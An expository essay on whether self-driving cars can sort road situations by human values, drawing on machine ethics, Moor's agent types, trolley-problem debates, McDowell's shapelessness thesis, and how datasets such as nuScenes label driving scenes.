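# Whether a machine can be given human moral understanding, and why driving scenes are hard to annotate with human values

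## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is the study of how computers might factor moral considerations into what they do. It draws on moral philosophy for accounts of what makes an action right, and on computer science for ways to turn those accounts into programs. Self-driving cars are a standard case because a car on a public road affects people who never agreed to deal with it. Most moral questions in driving are ordinary, though much of the writing about these cars concerns crashes in which somebody is bound to die.

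A car is behind a cyclist riding at 14 km/h on a two-lane road. Drivers generally may not cross the solid line down the middle, and a bend ahead may hide oncoming traffic. Another driver has come up close behind the car and is flashing his headlights. The car can wait, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line to give the cyclist plenty of room.

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) uses almost this case. He argues that crossing the line to make room for a cyclist is an ethical decision, though drivers may not think of it as one, because any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. Squeezing past puts the risk on the cyclist. Crossing the line moves some of it onto the car's passengers and anyone coming round the bend. Waiting delays two drivers and may provoke the one behind into overtaking.

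The person on the bicycle can be described as "cyclist, 14 km/h, 6 m ahead" or as "someone exposed who is owed room", and both are true at the same moment. The first description helps to calculate how much road the car needs to pass. If the car averages 40 km/h while it passes, and pulls in 10 m in front of the bicycle, the manoeuvre takes about three seconds. In that time, the car and an oncoming car at 60 km/h together cover nearly 90 m. The second description doesn't help with this calculation, but it gives a reason to wait until those 90 m are clear rather than make up for a shortfall by passing closer to the cyclist.

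A change to the scene can also affect one description much more than the other. If the cyclist is replaced by a runaway wheelie bin rolling at 14 km/h, the first description needs one new word, but the second becomes false. If the cyclist is replaced by a road worker, a horse and rider, or someone in a wheelchair, the size, shape and speed all change, but the second description still fits.

### From sensors to a path

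In the textbook design, a self-driving system works in stages. Cameras record images, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the distance to surfaces, and radar measures distance and speed. A detection program, these days a neural network, turns this data into a list of objects, each with a category, a position and a size. Tracking an object over a few frames adds its speed. An entry in the list might be "Cyclist, 14 km/h, 6 m ahead".

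Another program predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible tracks with a probability for each. For example, a cyclist will probably carry straight on but might swing out round a pothole. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. In a common arrangement, engineers set penalties for coming close to objects, braking hard, crossing lines and losing time, and the planner compares many candidate paths and takes the one with the lowest total penalty. A controller converts the chosen path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems combine several or all of these stages in a single network that runs from sensor data to path.

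Even the non-moral part of this involves a lot of guesswork about people. A detector can misclassify an object, and Goodall points out that even with a correct classification, the car still has to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road or is just standing on the pavement. He also describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, it looks like the start of a rear-end collision. A car that had to guarantee safety would need to dodge manoeuvres like this several times a day, which would itself be dangerous.

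Human annotation mostly happens before the car drives. *Annotation* means attaching labels to recorded data so that a system can learn from them or developers can test it on them. An annotator looks at a recorded frame, draws a box round the rider and the bicycle, and picks "cyclist" from the label set, which is the fixed list of categories and attributes that annotators may use. The detector learns to reproduce such choices on new frames. Prediction needs much less annotation, since the recording shows where the cyclist went next. Human preferences enter the planner in other ways, through penalties set by engineers or through recordings of human drivers for it to imitate.

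No one annotates scenes for the car while it drives, so it applies categories it learned earlier. A distinction missing from the labels can affect the driving only if the car learns it some other way, which does happen. If the drivers in the recordings gave cyclists a wide berth, for example, a planner that imitates them may do the same, even though the reason was never labeled.

A *value label* records what matters morally in a scene, such as "reckless" for the driver behind if he pulls out on the bend, "unfair to the cyclist" for the squeeze, or "owed extra care" for the person on the bicycle. Such labels are easy to add to a label set, but it is unclear whether annotators would apply them consistently, and whether a system trained on the results would learn what the annotators were responding to or only something correlated with it.

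This report takes the question of whether machines can do this kind of sorting from Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy (2019). In *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, they listed an inability to annotate and categorise the road in terms of human values and moral understanding among the limits of self-driving cars. They argued that a car without moral intelligence will treat moral situations as non-moral ones, going by the size, mass and speed of objects.

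### Four things a machine might be given

"Giving a machine moral understanding" could mean at least four things, and it is easy to argue for one using evidence about another.

Suppose the car hangs back, waits for a straight stretch with a clear view, and passes with two metres to spare. This behaviour is acceptable, but almost any mechanism could produce it. For example, a rule to stay two metres from every object above a certain size would do so, and the car would then give a wheelie bin the same space.

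Correct moral classification is different from good behaviour. A system that classifies correctly takes the recording and returns "owed extra care", the answer most people would give. It may be unable to drive, and even if it is installed in a car, its answers may not reach the planner. Conversely, a car that follows the two-metre rule behaves well on this road without any moral classification.

*Moral performance* is producing morally acceptable outputs, which include both behaviour and classifications. *Moral competence* is the capacity to produce them based on the considerations that make them acceptable. Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew this distinction in *Nature* in 2026 with language models in mind, but the definitions don't depend on language. Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, explained it to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's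 news service, using the example of lying. Deceiving a spouse is normally wrong, but it is usually fine if the reason is a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A morally competent judge therefore considers the reason for the lie and ignores the day.

The same test works on the road. If the impatient driver is replaced by an ambulance running its siren, the geometry and the pressure from behind stay the same, but there is a much better reason to get out of the way, perhaps even by crossing the line. If he is replaced by an equally impatient man in a more expensive car, nothing morally important changes. A system that treats the ambulance differently and the expensive car the same has passed one small check. But it might have passed by using a special rule for ambulances, so a single pair of cases is weak evidence that the system understands the moral difference.

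Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the terms competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky. He used competence to mean a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance to mean the use of that knowledge in actual situations. In linguistics the typical mismatch is a speaker who knows the grammar but garbles a sentence because he is tired. With machines the worry is the reverse, that they perform well with little underlying competence. Competence usually explains good performance in people, but Freire and colleagues warn that it is unsafe to infer competence from performance in language models.

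They also distinguish competence from two things people often confuse with it: moral agency, which is acting for moral reasons and being responsible for what one does, and moral status, which is being something that others can harm or owe consideration. A car might be competent in dealing with cyclists without anyone holding it morally responsible for its actions or thinking that scrapping it would wrong it.

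Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, define competence as the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons, which is close to what Freire and colleagues reserve for agency. They measure it from behaviour alone, by checking whether a system's verdicts are consistent with one another. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, start from a looser definition, the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which on its own would be performance. But they divide that ability into five parts that are more demanding than the definition. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has a similar sequence of four.

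Behind the cyclist, the five steps would be roughly as follows. The system has to pick out what is morally relevant, such as the rider's lack of protection and the blind bend, from a scene full of hedges and road signs. It has to weigh these features, so that the rider's safety counts for more than the other driver's hurry. It has to connect each feature with a reason for or against doing something, and then combine the reasons into one judgement. It also has to recognise when it lacks information it needs, in this case whether anything is coming. The later steps all depend on the first, and for a system that learns from annotated scenes, the label set strongly influences which features it can pick out.

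*Moral understanding* is grasping why something is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. A driving instructor has it if she can tell a pupil that cyclists get room because a small mistake by either party would hurt the cyclist far more than the driver, and can apply the same reasoning to mobility scooters, loose horses and things she has never come across. Her pupil may already respond to the right features without being able to explain why. So it seems possible to have competence without understanding, but the two are similar enough that people confuse them without noticing. May himself told the UAB Reporter that "You can perform well but not understand", using "understand" where his own definition calls for "competence".

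### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

An older classification, by the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor, sorts machines into four kinds of ethical agent. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) summarizes it.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. One of Moor's examples is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A navigation app would also qualify if it sent commuter traffic down the lane where the cyclist rides, because the cyclist would be worse off even though the app contains nothing about cyclists.

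An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground and cash machines that check the balance before paying out, and he calls such mechanisms "designed reflexes". Automatic emergency braking is a similar mechanism in a car. The two-metre rule is another, and it shows the weakness of this type of agent, because on a narrow road it makes the car cross the line whether or not that is wise.

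An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The driving example has to be hypothetical. The car would represent the rider's exposure, the line, the possible oncoming driver and the delay to the man behind as considerations that bear on each other. It would hold back on the bend, cross the line on the straight, and make way for the ambulance. Moor thought such agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", which anticipates the contrast between competence and performance.

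*Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements too, and they have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Ordinary human drivers are an example, including the one flashing his headlights.

The boundary between implicit and explicit agents matters most for cars, and it is less firm than the labels suggest. Yilmaz (2017), in *Quantum Cognition Models of Ethical Decision-Making in Human Behavior Simulation*, describes it as the difference between rule-based and knowledge-based systems. That does not fit Moor's own text very well, since his main example of explicit agents is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which run on three rules. For Moor, an agent is explicit if it interprets and adjusts its principles to suit the situation. In an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he allowed that the difference may sometimes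 be one of degree and that one agent can be of several kinds at once, as a car with emergency braking and a weighing planner would be. He also wrote there that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, a qualification that allows good performance to count and that the 2009 summary omits.

Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents. He thought researchers who settled for implicit ones would be "content with too little", and that the question of whether a machine could ever be a full agent could wait. He preferred to judge a robot's competence in an area by its justifications rather than by how often its decisions matched people's, since people disagree about ethics. A persuasive justification from a machine would have been strong evidence in 2009, but language models now write them easily. They are trained on huge amounts of text that,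 according to the UAB Reporter, include the standard moral test questions and commentary on the answers. A car could give a faultless explanation of why it stayed behind the cyclist even if that explanation had played no part in its braking.

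## The argument that machines cannot sort situations by human values

Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy's complaint in *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* is about what a car can pick out of a scene. They reach it indirectly, by criticising others for describing self-driving cars either as better decision-makers than people or as decision-makers with something missing.

### The safety argument and the ethical challenge

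They call the optimistic description the safety argument. American road safety statistics attribute the critical reason for 94% of crashes to the driver. Machines don't drink, get tired or look at phones, so replacing drivers with them should save lives.

Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy object that this counts only people's bad decisions. Human drivers also make an enormous number of good ones, and a self-driving car has to match those before removing the bad ones brings any gain. It will also have its own failures, such as sensor errors and misclassified objects. They doubt that the data can settle the matter soon. Goodall had estimated that a car would have to drive 1.1 million km without a crash, or 482 million km without a fatal one, to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver.

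Even a clear gain in safety would leave a question about values open. Goodall cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's point that society might reject a drop in total deaths if fewer people died in cars but more cyclists were killed. Someone who looked only at the total would miss this shift in who dies.

The pessimistic description, which Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy call the ethical challenge, comes mainly from Lin. He thinks some driving decisions need "a sense of ethics", which is very hard to turn into an algorithm. Goodall supports him by arguing that even a perfectly functioning car will sometimes crash, that some crashes call for complex ethical decisions, and that there is no obvious way to encode human ethics in a computer.

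One of Goodall's examples shows how a program with no moral words in it can still produce a moral result. Suppose a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and its program picks the cheaper collision. It will hit the one wearing a helmet, because he is less likely to suffer a costly brain injury. The programmers only meant to keep costs down, but the car penalises people for wearing helmets.

### The argument in numbered steps

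Put as premises and a conclusion, the ethical challenge runs roughly as follows.

1. The road is laden with human values. Drivers, pedestrians, cyclists, children and animals meet on it unpredictably, and some of these meetings are morally loaded.
2. The car's decisions affect those values whatever its programmers told it to do, even if it only classifies objects by size and shape.
3. The car goes by measurements of objects, namely their size, mass and speed.
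4. Therefore, without moral intelligence, the car treats moral situations as non-moral ones.

Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy attribute most of this argument to Lin. They mention the inability to annotate the road in terms of human values only in their abstract, where they write that the new risks "are framed as decisional limitations", which leaves some doubt about how far they endorse the claim.

It's hard to deny that values are at stake on the road or that the car's choices affect them. The claim about size, mass and speed is weaker because it leaves out the detector's categories, such as "cyclist". A working car can tell a child from a wheelie bin of the same height. A more careful premise would be that none of the car's categories is a value label.

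With that change, the conclusion follows only if values cannot influence the car in any other way, but they can also do so through the planner's penalties. If the penalty for coming close to a person is much higher than for a bin, the planner treats the two differently, in a way that matches a moral difference. Lin could fairly reply that the engineers did the moral sorting and the car merely applies the result, which makes it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. But saying that the car relies on moral sorting people did in advance is a much milder complaint than saying that it treats moral situations as non-moral.

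Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy also make their own criticism of the ethical challenge. They think Lin treats human and artificial driving intelligence as if they had the same structure. They warn that a car's morality may not be comparable with a person's, and that if it isn't, the measures people use to judge each other won't suit it. They would rather ask how engineers programmed the car to respond, how it classified objects, people and relationships, and whether its moral analysis was fixed in advance or learned.

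This warning is in tension with the claim about annotation, because a machine that fails to sort road situations by human values fails only by a human standard. The two are compatible if some human categories matter more to a car than others. The driver flashing his headlights behind the cyclist would benefit from the idea of patience because he is impatient. A car that never gets impatient has little use for that idea, but it may badly need the category "owed extra care".

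### Whether crash dilemmas bear on driving

Lin's examples are mostly unavoidable crashes modelled on the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's original, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a version for cars, the car can either carry on into five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

According to Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy, the car industry generally thought that crashes in which a car must choose whom to hit were too insignificant to justify the investment. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubted that they could happen. A car going slowly enough to control whom it hits can probably stop.

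Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected more fundamentally that the driver in a trolley case knows what each choice will do, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities. They wrote that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". Trolley cases also leave out who caused the danger and whether the manufacturer has a special duty to protect the car's passengers.

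Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers with the standard model of choice under risk. The car assigns a degree of confidence, *cr*(ω), to each of several possible states of the world, ω, and a function *u* scores how good or bad an outcome is. If *a*(ω) is the outcome of action *a* in state ω, the car should choose the action with the highest sum of *cr*(ω) × *u*(*a*(ω)) over all the states.

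To use invented numbers, suppose the car behind the cyclist scores a head-on collision at −1,000, the delay from waiting at −2, and a clean pass at 0. On the bend, the car estimates a 2% chance that crossing the line will end in a collision, so crossing has an expected score of −20 and the car waits. On the straight, the chance is 0.1%, so crossing has an expected score of −1 and the car passes.

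The car's sensors and prediction program can supply the percentages, but somebody has to set the −1,000 and the −2 by deciding what counts as a loss and how bad it is. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with this decision, because making the outcomes certain lets a philosopher vary one property at a time and see whether it makes a moral difference. He compares this with the ideal gas law, which describes gases that don't exist but is still useful for real ones.

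In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible, so it must also matter whether the car does the harm or only allows it. Real crashes involve other considerations, such as who was at fault, but he points out that these don't make this distinction irrelevant.

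He gives up one popular use of trolley cases, as input to a program that determines whom the car hits. Such programs assume the car has information on how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, and they need explicit rules that learned driving systems don't normally follow.

Keeling's reply works for properties that show up when outcomes are certain, but less well for the squeeze past the cyclist, which will probably end with nobody hurt. Putting the cyclist at risk may wrong him even if he rides on unharmed. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include the squeeze itself, so *u* could penalize it. But a case in which everyone knows from the start that the cyclist will be fine does little to show how large the penalty should be. Nyholm and Smids are therefore still partly right about ordinary driving.

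The writer of a trolley case has already sorted the situation, telling the reader that there are five pedestrians and one passenger and that nothing else about them matters. A real car has to get from camera images to such a description, which is where the annotation problem arises. In *Artificial Driving Intelligence and Moral Agency*, Cunneen, Mullins and colleagues (2019) propose a use for the trolley dilemma that is closer to this problem. They want to use it to identify how human and artificial driving intelligence differ before anyone uses it to choose between moral theories.

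### Three meanings of "cannot"

"A car cannot annotate the road in terms of human values" could mean that nobody has yet built a car that does it. It could also mean that nobody ever will, because value words don't correspond to anything that can be described by shapes, distances and speeds. Or it could mean that a car might attach all the right labels without understanding them.

The evidence that Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy cite supports only the claim that nobody had built a machine that could sort situations by human values. They cite Goodall's remark that there was no obvious way to encode human morals in software, and a paper by Kumfer and colleagues, who found nothing in existing programming that supports moral decisions and added that perhaps nothing ever would. They also quote Dogan and colleagues, who wrote that a car can't cope with situations its programmer did not anticipate.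 These are mostly observations about the engineering of the mid-2010s, and new engineering can overturn them. Some current models already describe scenes in moral terms.

None of this rules out a machine that could assign value labels, and "perhaps it never will" is a guess. It also doesn't show that a car with perfect labels would fail to understand them. That depends on whether algorithms can mean anything by the symbols they process, which is a separate dispute.

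### Could an outsider learn the word "reckless"?

The best argument that nobody could build a car that sorts situations by human values comes from the philosopher John McDowell. He was arguing against a theory about words like "cruel", "generous" and "reckless", not writing about machines. Philosophers call these words *thick* because they seem to describe and evaluate at once.

On the theory he attacked, such words have two separable parts, a description and an evaluation. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that, on this theory, to call something reckless is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities A, B and C, and that one disapproves of it because of them. Croom points out in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that a person could then master the word without sharing the evaluation. This would make road scenes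 much easier to annotate, because annotators could teach the car A, B and C and leave the disapproval to people.

McDowell thought there might be no A, B and C to find. He accepted that two scenes can't differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way (philosophers say that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral). But it doesn't follow that all reckless acts have something in common that can be stated without a word like "reckless". Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a 1981 passage in which McDowell wrote, "Understanding why just those things belong together may essentially require understanding the supervening term." This idea is now called *shapelessness*, the thesis that the things a value word applies to share no pattern that can be stated without value words.

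Philosophers usually support the claim that no non-evaluative pattern lies behind a value word by considering outsiders. In a version by Debbie Roberts that Väyrynen quotes, if there were such a pattern, an outsider could learn it by watching how insiders use the word, then copy them without engaging with their evaluations. Roberts finds this implausible, and a ready explanation is that there is no pattern to learn. Another philosopher, Little, uses the example of cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not, and she sees no way to say what the cruel things share without using the idea of cruelty.

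"Reckless" is a good word to test this on because it looks more measurable than "cruel". An outsider might start by listing high speed, crossing a solid line on a bend, and running a red light. But an ambulance driver can run a red light with great care. Driving at 30 km/h is reckless outside a school gate when children are pouring out, and so is stopping in the fast lane to photograph a sunset. The outsider can add an exception for each of these cases, but will then need more.

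A definition works better than a list. Reckless driving is, roughly, knowingly taking an unjustified risk of hurting someone. A machine can estimate much of the risk from distances and speeds. It is harder to tell what the driver knows, because a driver who knows his brakes are worn looks the same on camera as one who doesn't. But the recording is only missing a non-moral fact, which a mechanic's letter on the passenger seat would supply.

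McDowell's argument applies to the word "unjustified". Getting a passenger with a heart attack to hospital may justify a risk that being late for a film doesn't. The outsider could replace the word with a calculation, calling a risk unjustified if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. But someone would then have to rate the heart attack, the film and the cyclist's fright against each other, and those ratings are evaluations.

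So the measurable part of "reckless" can be separated, to some extent, from the part that depends on human values. A car could detect the measurable part, which is much of the concept, without using any value words, but it would need people's help with the rest. "Unfair to the cyclist" has a smaller measurable part, so the car would need more help applying it.

This explains how "reckless" could be shapeless but doesn't show that it is. McDowell wrote only that there "may" be no pattern, and Väyrynen found no direct argument for the thesis in the literature. The strongest conclusion he had seen anyone explicitly defend was that value words are shapeless for all we know, and he replied that, as far as he knows, they may not be.

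Väyrynen also argues that other words are as hard to define as value words. It is notoriously hard to define "horse", "red" or "painful" without using those words. Yet image classifiers have learned to label horses from examples, though nobody has defined a horse in terms of pixels, so the lack of a definition can't by itself stop a machine from learning a label. A follower of McDowell might answer that horses share an anatomy, while reckless acts share nothing except being reckless, but this claim about reckless acts is the thesis in dispute.

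McDowell would probably not mind comparing value words with other words, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire when they learn the rule. But pocket calculators continue series of numbers reliably. If value words depend on human practice only in the way arithmetic does, this dependence doesn't stop a machine from getting the answers right. McDowell could reply that the calculator doesn't understand what it is doing, but he would then be claiming only that a machine wouldn't grasp the labels, not that it couldn't produce them.

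### Patterns that nobody can state

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) defends the view that there is a pattern. It starts from how ordinary facts change our moral judgements. We think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also cost many more lives. McDowell can accept this, since it only shows that moral judgements depend on non-moral facts.

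Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument is about how people learn words. People hear a word like "reckless" applied to a limited number of cases and can then apply it correctly to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which learners come to recognise. Otherwise, in their view, it would be incredible that people use the word so consistently. Tsu (2012) sets out this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* in order to criticise it.

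The common feature doesn't have to be simple. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, so one game may resemble a second in one way and the second may resemble a third in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game then has at least one of the features that make games similar, and "this or that or the other" is still a pattern. The pattern for "reckless" might begin "too fast for the view ahead, or too close to someone unprotected, or…" Tsu adds that such a pattern has to be more than a list of cases, since a list of past cases doesn't help classify a new one.

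Tsu has several objections. Following Jay Garfield, he doubts that people could learn a pattern too complicated for anyone to state. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people compare new cases with typical examples, which is why they take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Other researchers think people learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't". People can also use a word consistently for things whose underlying makeup is quite different. "Jade", for example, covers jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that differ in structure and chemistry.

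These are reasonable objections to the claim that there *must* be a shared pattern, but they do little to support the view that a machine can't learn value words. Computers can compare cases with typical examples and apply rules of thumb with exceptions. Garfield's doubt is also somewhat weaker now, at least for machines, because neural networks routinely learn from examples to make distinctions that nobody can write down.

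Suppose a network trained on labelled clips learned to apply "reckless" just as sensible drivers do, even to clips unlike any it had seen. The pattern would be somewhere in millions of numerical settings, and nobody could state it in a sentence. It would still be the kind of pattern Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue for, since on Tsu's account they allow it to be enormously complex.

McDowell could still say that someone who lacked the word "reckless" could study the network's settings for years without seeing why those clips belong together. He would find it harder to maintain that no non-evaluative pattern exists, because the network gets from pixels to the right grouping, and its settings are in effect a very long description of how. Väyrynen stresses that shapelessness is supposed to hold in principle, and that it doesn't follow if the patterns are merely too complex for language or thought.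 So a pattern that learners can pick up but nobody can state would fit Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view completely. It would fit McDowell's only if he settled for a weaker claim about what people can understand, which would be no obstacle to building the car.

Whether a network could do this is an empirical question. It would be much like Roberts's outsider, who watches insiders use a word and tries to apply it to new cases without caring about what they care about. Any limited set of examples fits many patterns, so the network may learn the wrong one. If most of the reckless drivers in the clips swerve, it may learn to detect swerving and miss the driver who holds a steady course towards someone on a crossing.

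The best test is a case nobody had in mind when labelling the clips. For example, a driver might cut sharply in front of a self-driving car, counting on it to brake. People who know what "reckless" means can discuss whether this is reckless, even if they have never seen it done. A high score on familiar clips is only weak evidence that a network would classify this case as they do.

### Moral sensitivity

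Joris Graff's *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) applies this kind of worry directly to machines. Graff draws on McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle, who think good judgement depends on moral sensitivity, a practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally and how. In an earlier essay, *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell wrote that a kind person has "a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement" that situations impose on behaviour. She is aware of the requirement, and it is her reason for acting, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct.

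Graff argues that machines working from fixed rules are too rigid to sort situations by human values, which is a version of the view that no set of rules covers every case. His argument about machines that learn from examples is more relevant to annotation. He thinks such machines are liable to generalise in undesirable ways because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the background of common interests, feelings and habits that leads people to take the same lesson from the same examples.

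Tsu gives an example of how much this background can matter. An elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. Someone who grew up with the Chinese idea of filial piety sees an act of piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone would call them pious.

The foreigner might fail to see the point of the word, or he might apply it wrongly next time, but only the second would make him a bad annotator. Graff's argument therefore depends on the missing background causing mistakes. He gives a reason to expect some, but doesn't show how many there would be or that more examples couldn't correct them. He concludes only that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, and thinks they may still be workable in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less. Driving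 might be one of these areas, because it is a narrow task with published rules and most of the people involved want the same few things, such as not being hit or held up.

The body may be another source of moral sensitivity. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* is an abstract about the relevance of hormones, emotional sensation and interoception (sensing what is going on inside one's own body), and whether computers could plausibly emulate them. A driver who also cycles may remember the draught of a lorry passing her elbow, and so recognise a close pass as frightening even when nobody gets hurt. A car has no such memory, but it could learn from cyclists' reports which passes frighten them and label those passes accurately.

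## How driving scenes are labelled, and what the labels leave out

A car can learn to recognise a frightening pass only if somebody has recorded in the training data which passes were frightening, or something close to it. The large public driving datasets show what annotators do record. One of the most used is nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy filmed in Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, taken by cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The dataset is old for this field, but *OmniScene* (2025) still used it to test a driving system.

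### One clip, step by step

If the car stuck behind the cyclist had been recording for nuScenes, somebody would first have had to choose the clip. Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand from many hours of driving, looking for busy junctions, rare things like ambulances and animals, and potentially dangerous situations such as jaywalkers and drivers behaving incorrectly. So a person makes something like a moral judgement before annotation starts. The labels record little of it, because the label set contains neither "jaywalker" nor "incorrect behaviour".

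Annotators then label two moments per second, or about 40 for the clip. A cyclist riding at 14 km/h covers nearly 2 m between labelled moments, and a car that takes three seconds to pass the cyclist is labelled about six times as it does so. The instant when the car's mirror comes closest to the rider's elbow may well fall between two labelled moments, where software has to estimate the positions.

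At each labelled moment, an annotator gives every relevant object a class and a three-dimensional box that records the object's position, size and heading. All the boxes around the same object share an identity, which links them into a track.

nuScenes also has eight attributes, which record whether a vehicle is moving, stopped or parked, whether a pedestrian is moving, standing, or sitting or lying down, and whether a cycle has a rider. *CAR* (2021), which adds attributes to Cityscapes, an older collection of street scenes, has ten for pedestrians alone. It warns that some attributes, even whether a vehicle is parked, are hard to judge from the object itself, so the annotator has to look at the kerb and the traffic around it. To apply the label "unfair to the cyclist", the annotator would also have to look at the gap, the bend and the driver behind.

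Written instructions tell annotators how to label unclear cases. In nuScenes, the box around a bicycle includes its rider but leaves out a person standing beside it. Wheelie bins, shopping trolleys and wheelbarrows each count as a "pushable or pullable object". These rules keep annotators consistent, even where another rule would have been just as sensible.

Finally, other people check the annotations. Caesar and colleagues relied on expert annotators and several rounds of validation. Reviewers can catch a loose box, a track that jumps from one pedestrian to another, or a child marked as an adult. But they compare the annotations with the instructions, so they have no reason to notice a distinction that the instructions don't include.

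### The classes nearest to a value

nuScenes has 23 classes.

| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| People (7) | adult, child, construction worker, police officer, wheelchair, pushchair, personal mobility device (such as a scooter) |
| Vehicles (10) | car, truck, trailer, rigid bus, articulated bus, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, ambulance, police vehicle |
| Movable objects (4) | barrier, traffic cone, debris, pushable or pullable object |
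| Other (2) | animal, bicycle rack |

None of these is a value label, but a few come close. Drivers almost always owe children extra care, so a planner with a higher penalty for coming near a "child" would get most of the benefit of a value label. The same goes for "wheelchair". "Ambulance" is a poorer substitute, since other drivers need to make way for an ambulance only when it is on an emergency call, and the class is the same when it isn't.

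The cyclist appears as a "bicycle" with the attribute "with rider", in the same group as trucks. But anyone riding a bicycle is exposed, so a planner can still infer this morally important fact from the labels if an engineer thinks to program it.

Much of this detail disappears when researchers compare their detectors. The survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that the nuScenes detection test requires only 10 classes. The organisers merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian", and left wheelchairs, pushchairs, ambulances, police vehicles and animals out of the scoring. A detector can therefore come top without telling a child from an adult. The organisers probably did this because a score based on a handful of wheelchairs would be unreliable, but the classes lost are mostly those most closely tied to human values.

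A label also doesn't help much if it has few examples. nuImages, a companion collection of 93,000 images, has about 166,000 annotated people and 333,000 annotated vehicles, and its labels include "child" and "wheelchair". *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined nuImages and other driving collections. Its annotators recorded the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people, and found extremely few children and wheelchair users.

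The Waymo Open Dataset, from the driverless taxi company Waymo, has much coarser box labels: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. They do not separate children from adults. But a company's public labels are a poor guide to what its cars can recognise. Waymo's taxis respond to school buses and ambulances, which have the same box label as every other vehicle in the public dataset.

### Labels for risk, intention and reasons

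Researchers have also asked annotators for judgments that a bounding box can't record. For DRAMA, a 2023 dataset from Honda's American research institute, annotators watched 17,785 two-second clips from Tokyo. They marked the object that posed a risk to the driver and wrote down what it was, where it was and why it mattered. Because they judged risk from the driver's point of view, a cyclist and a mattress in the road can get the same label if both would make the driver brake, even though only the cyclist can be hurt.

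Pedestrian intention is further from what sensors measure. For the PIE dataset of 2019, researchers at York University in Toronto filmed over six hours of driving and asked viewers whether each of 1,842 pedestrians wanted to cross the road. The viewers saw only what happened before the person crossed or didn't, and the researchers reported very close agreement among them. So people can apply a label consistently without a definition in metres and seconds. This is only slightly encouraging for value labels, because there is a fact about whether someone wants to cross, and viewers with different moral views can all see the signs of it.

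BDD-X, from 2018, contains written explanations for about 7,000 clips, or 77 hours of driving. Annotators described what the driver was doing and why, as a driving instructor might. They had not been in the car, so the reasons they gave fit the driving but may not have been the driver's own. Agreement on free text is also hard to measure. One annotator may write that the driver is giving the cyclist room, and another that he is waiting for a clear road, even though both understood the scene the same way.

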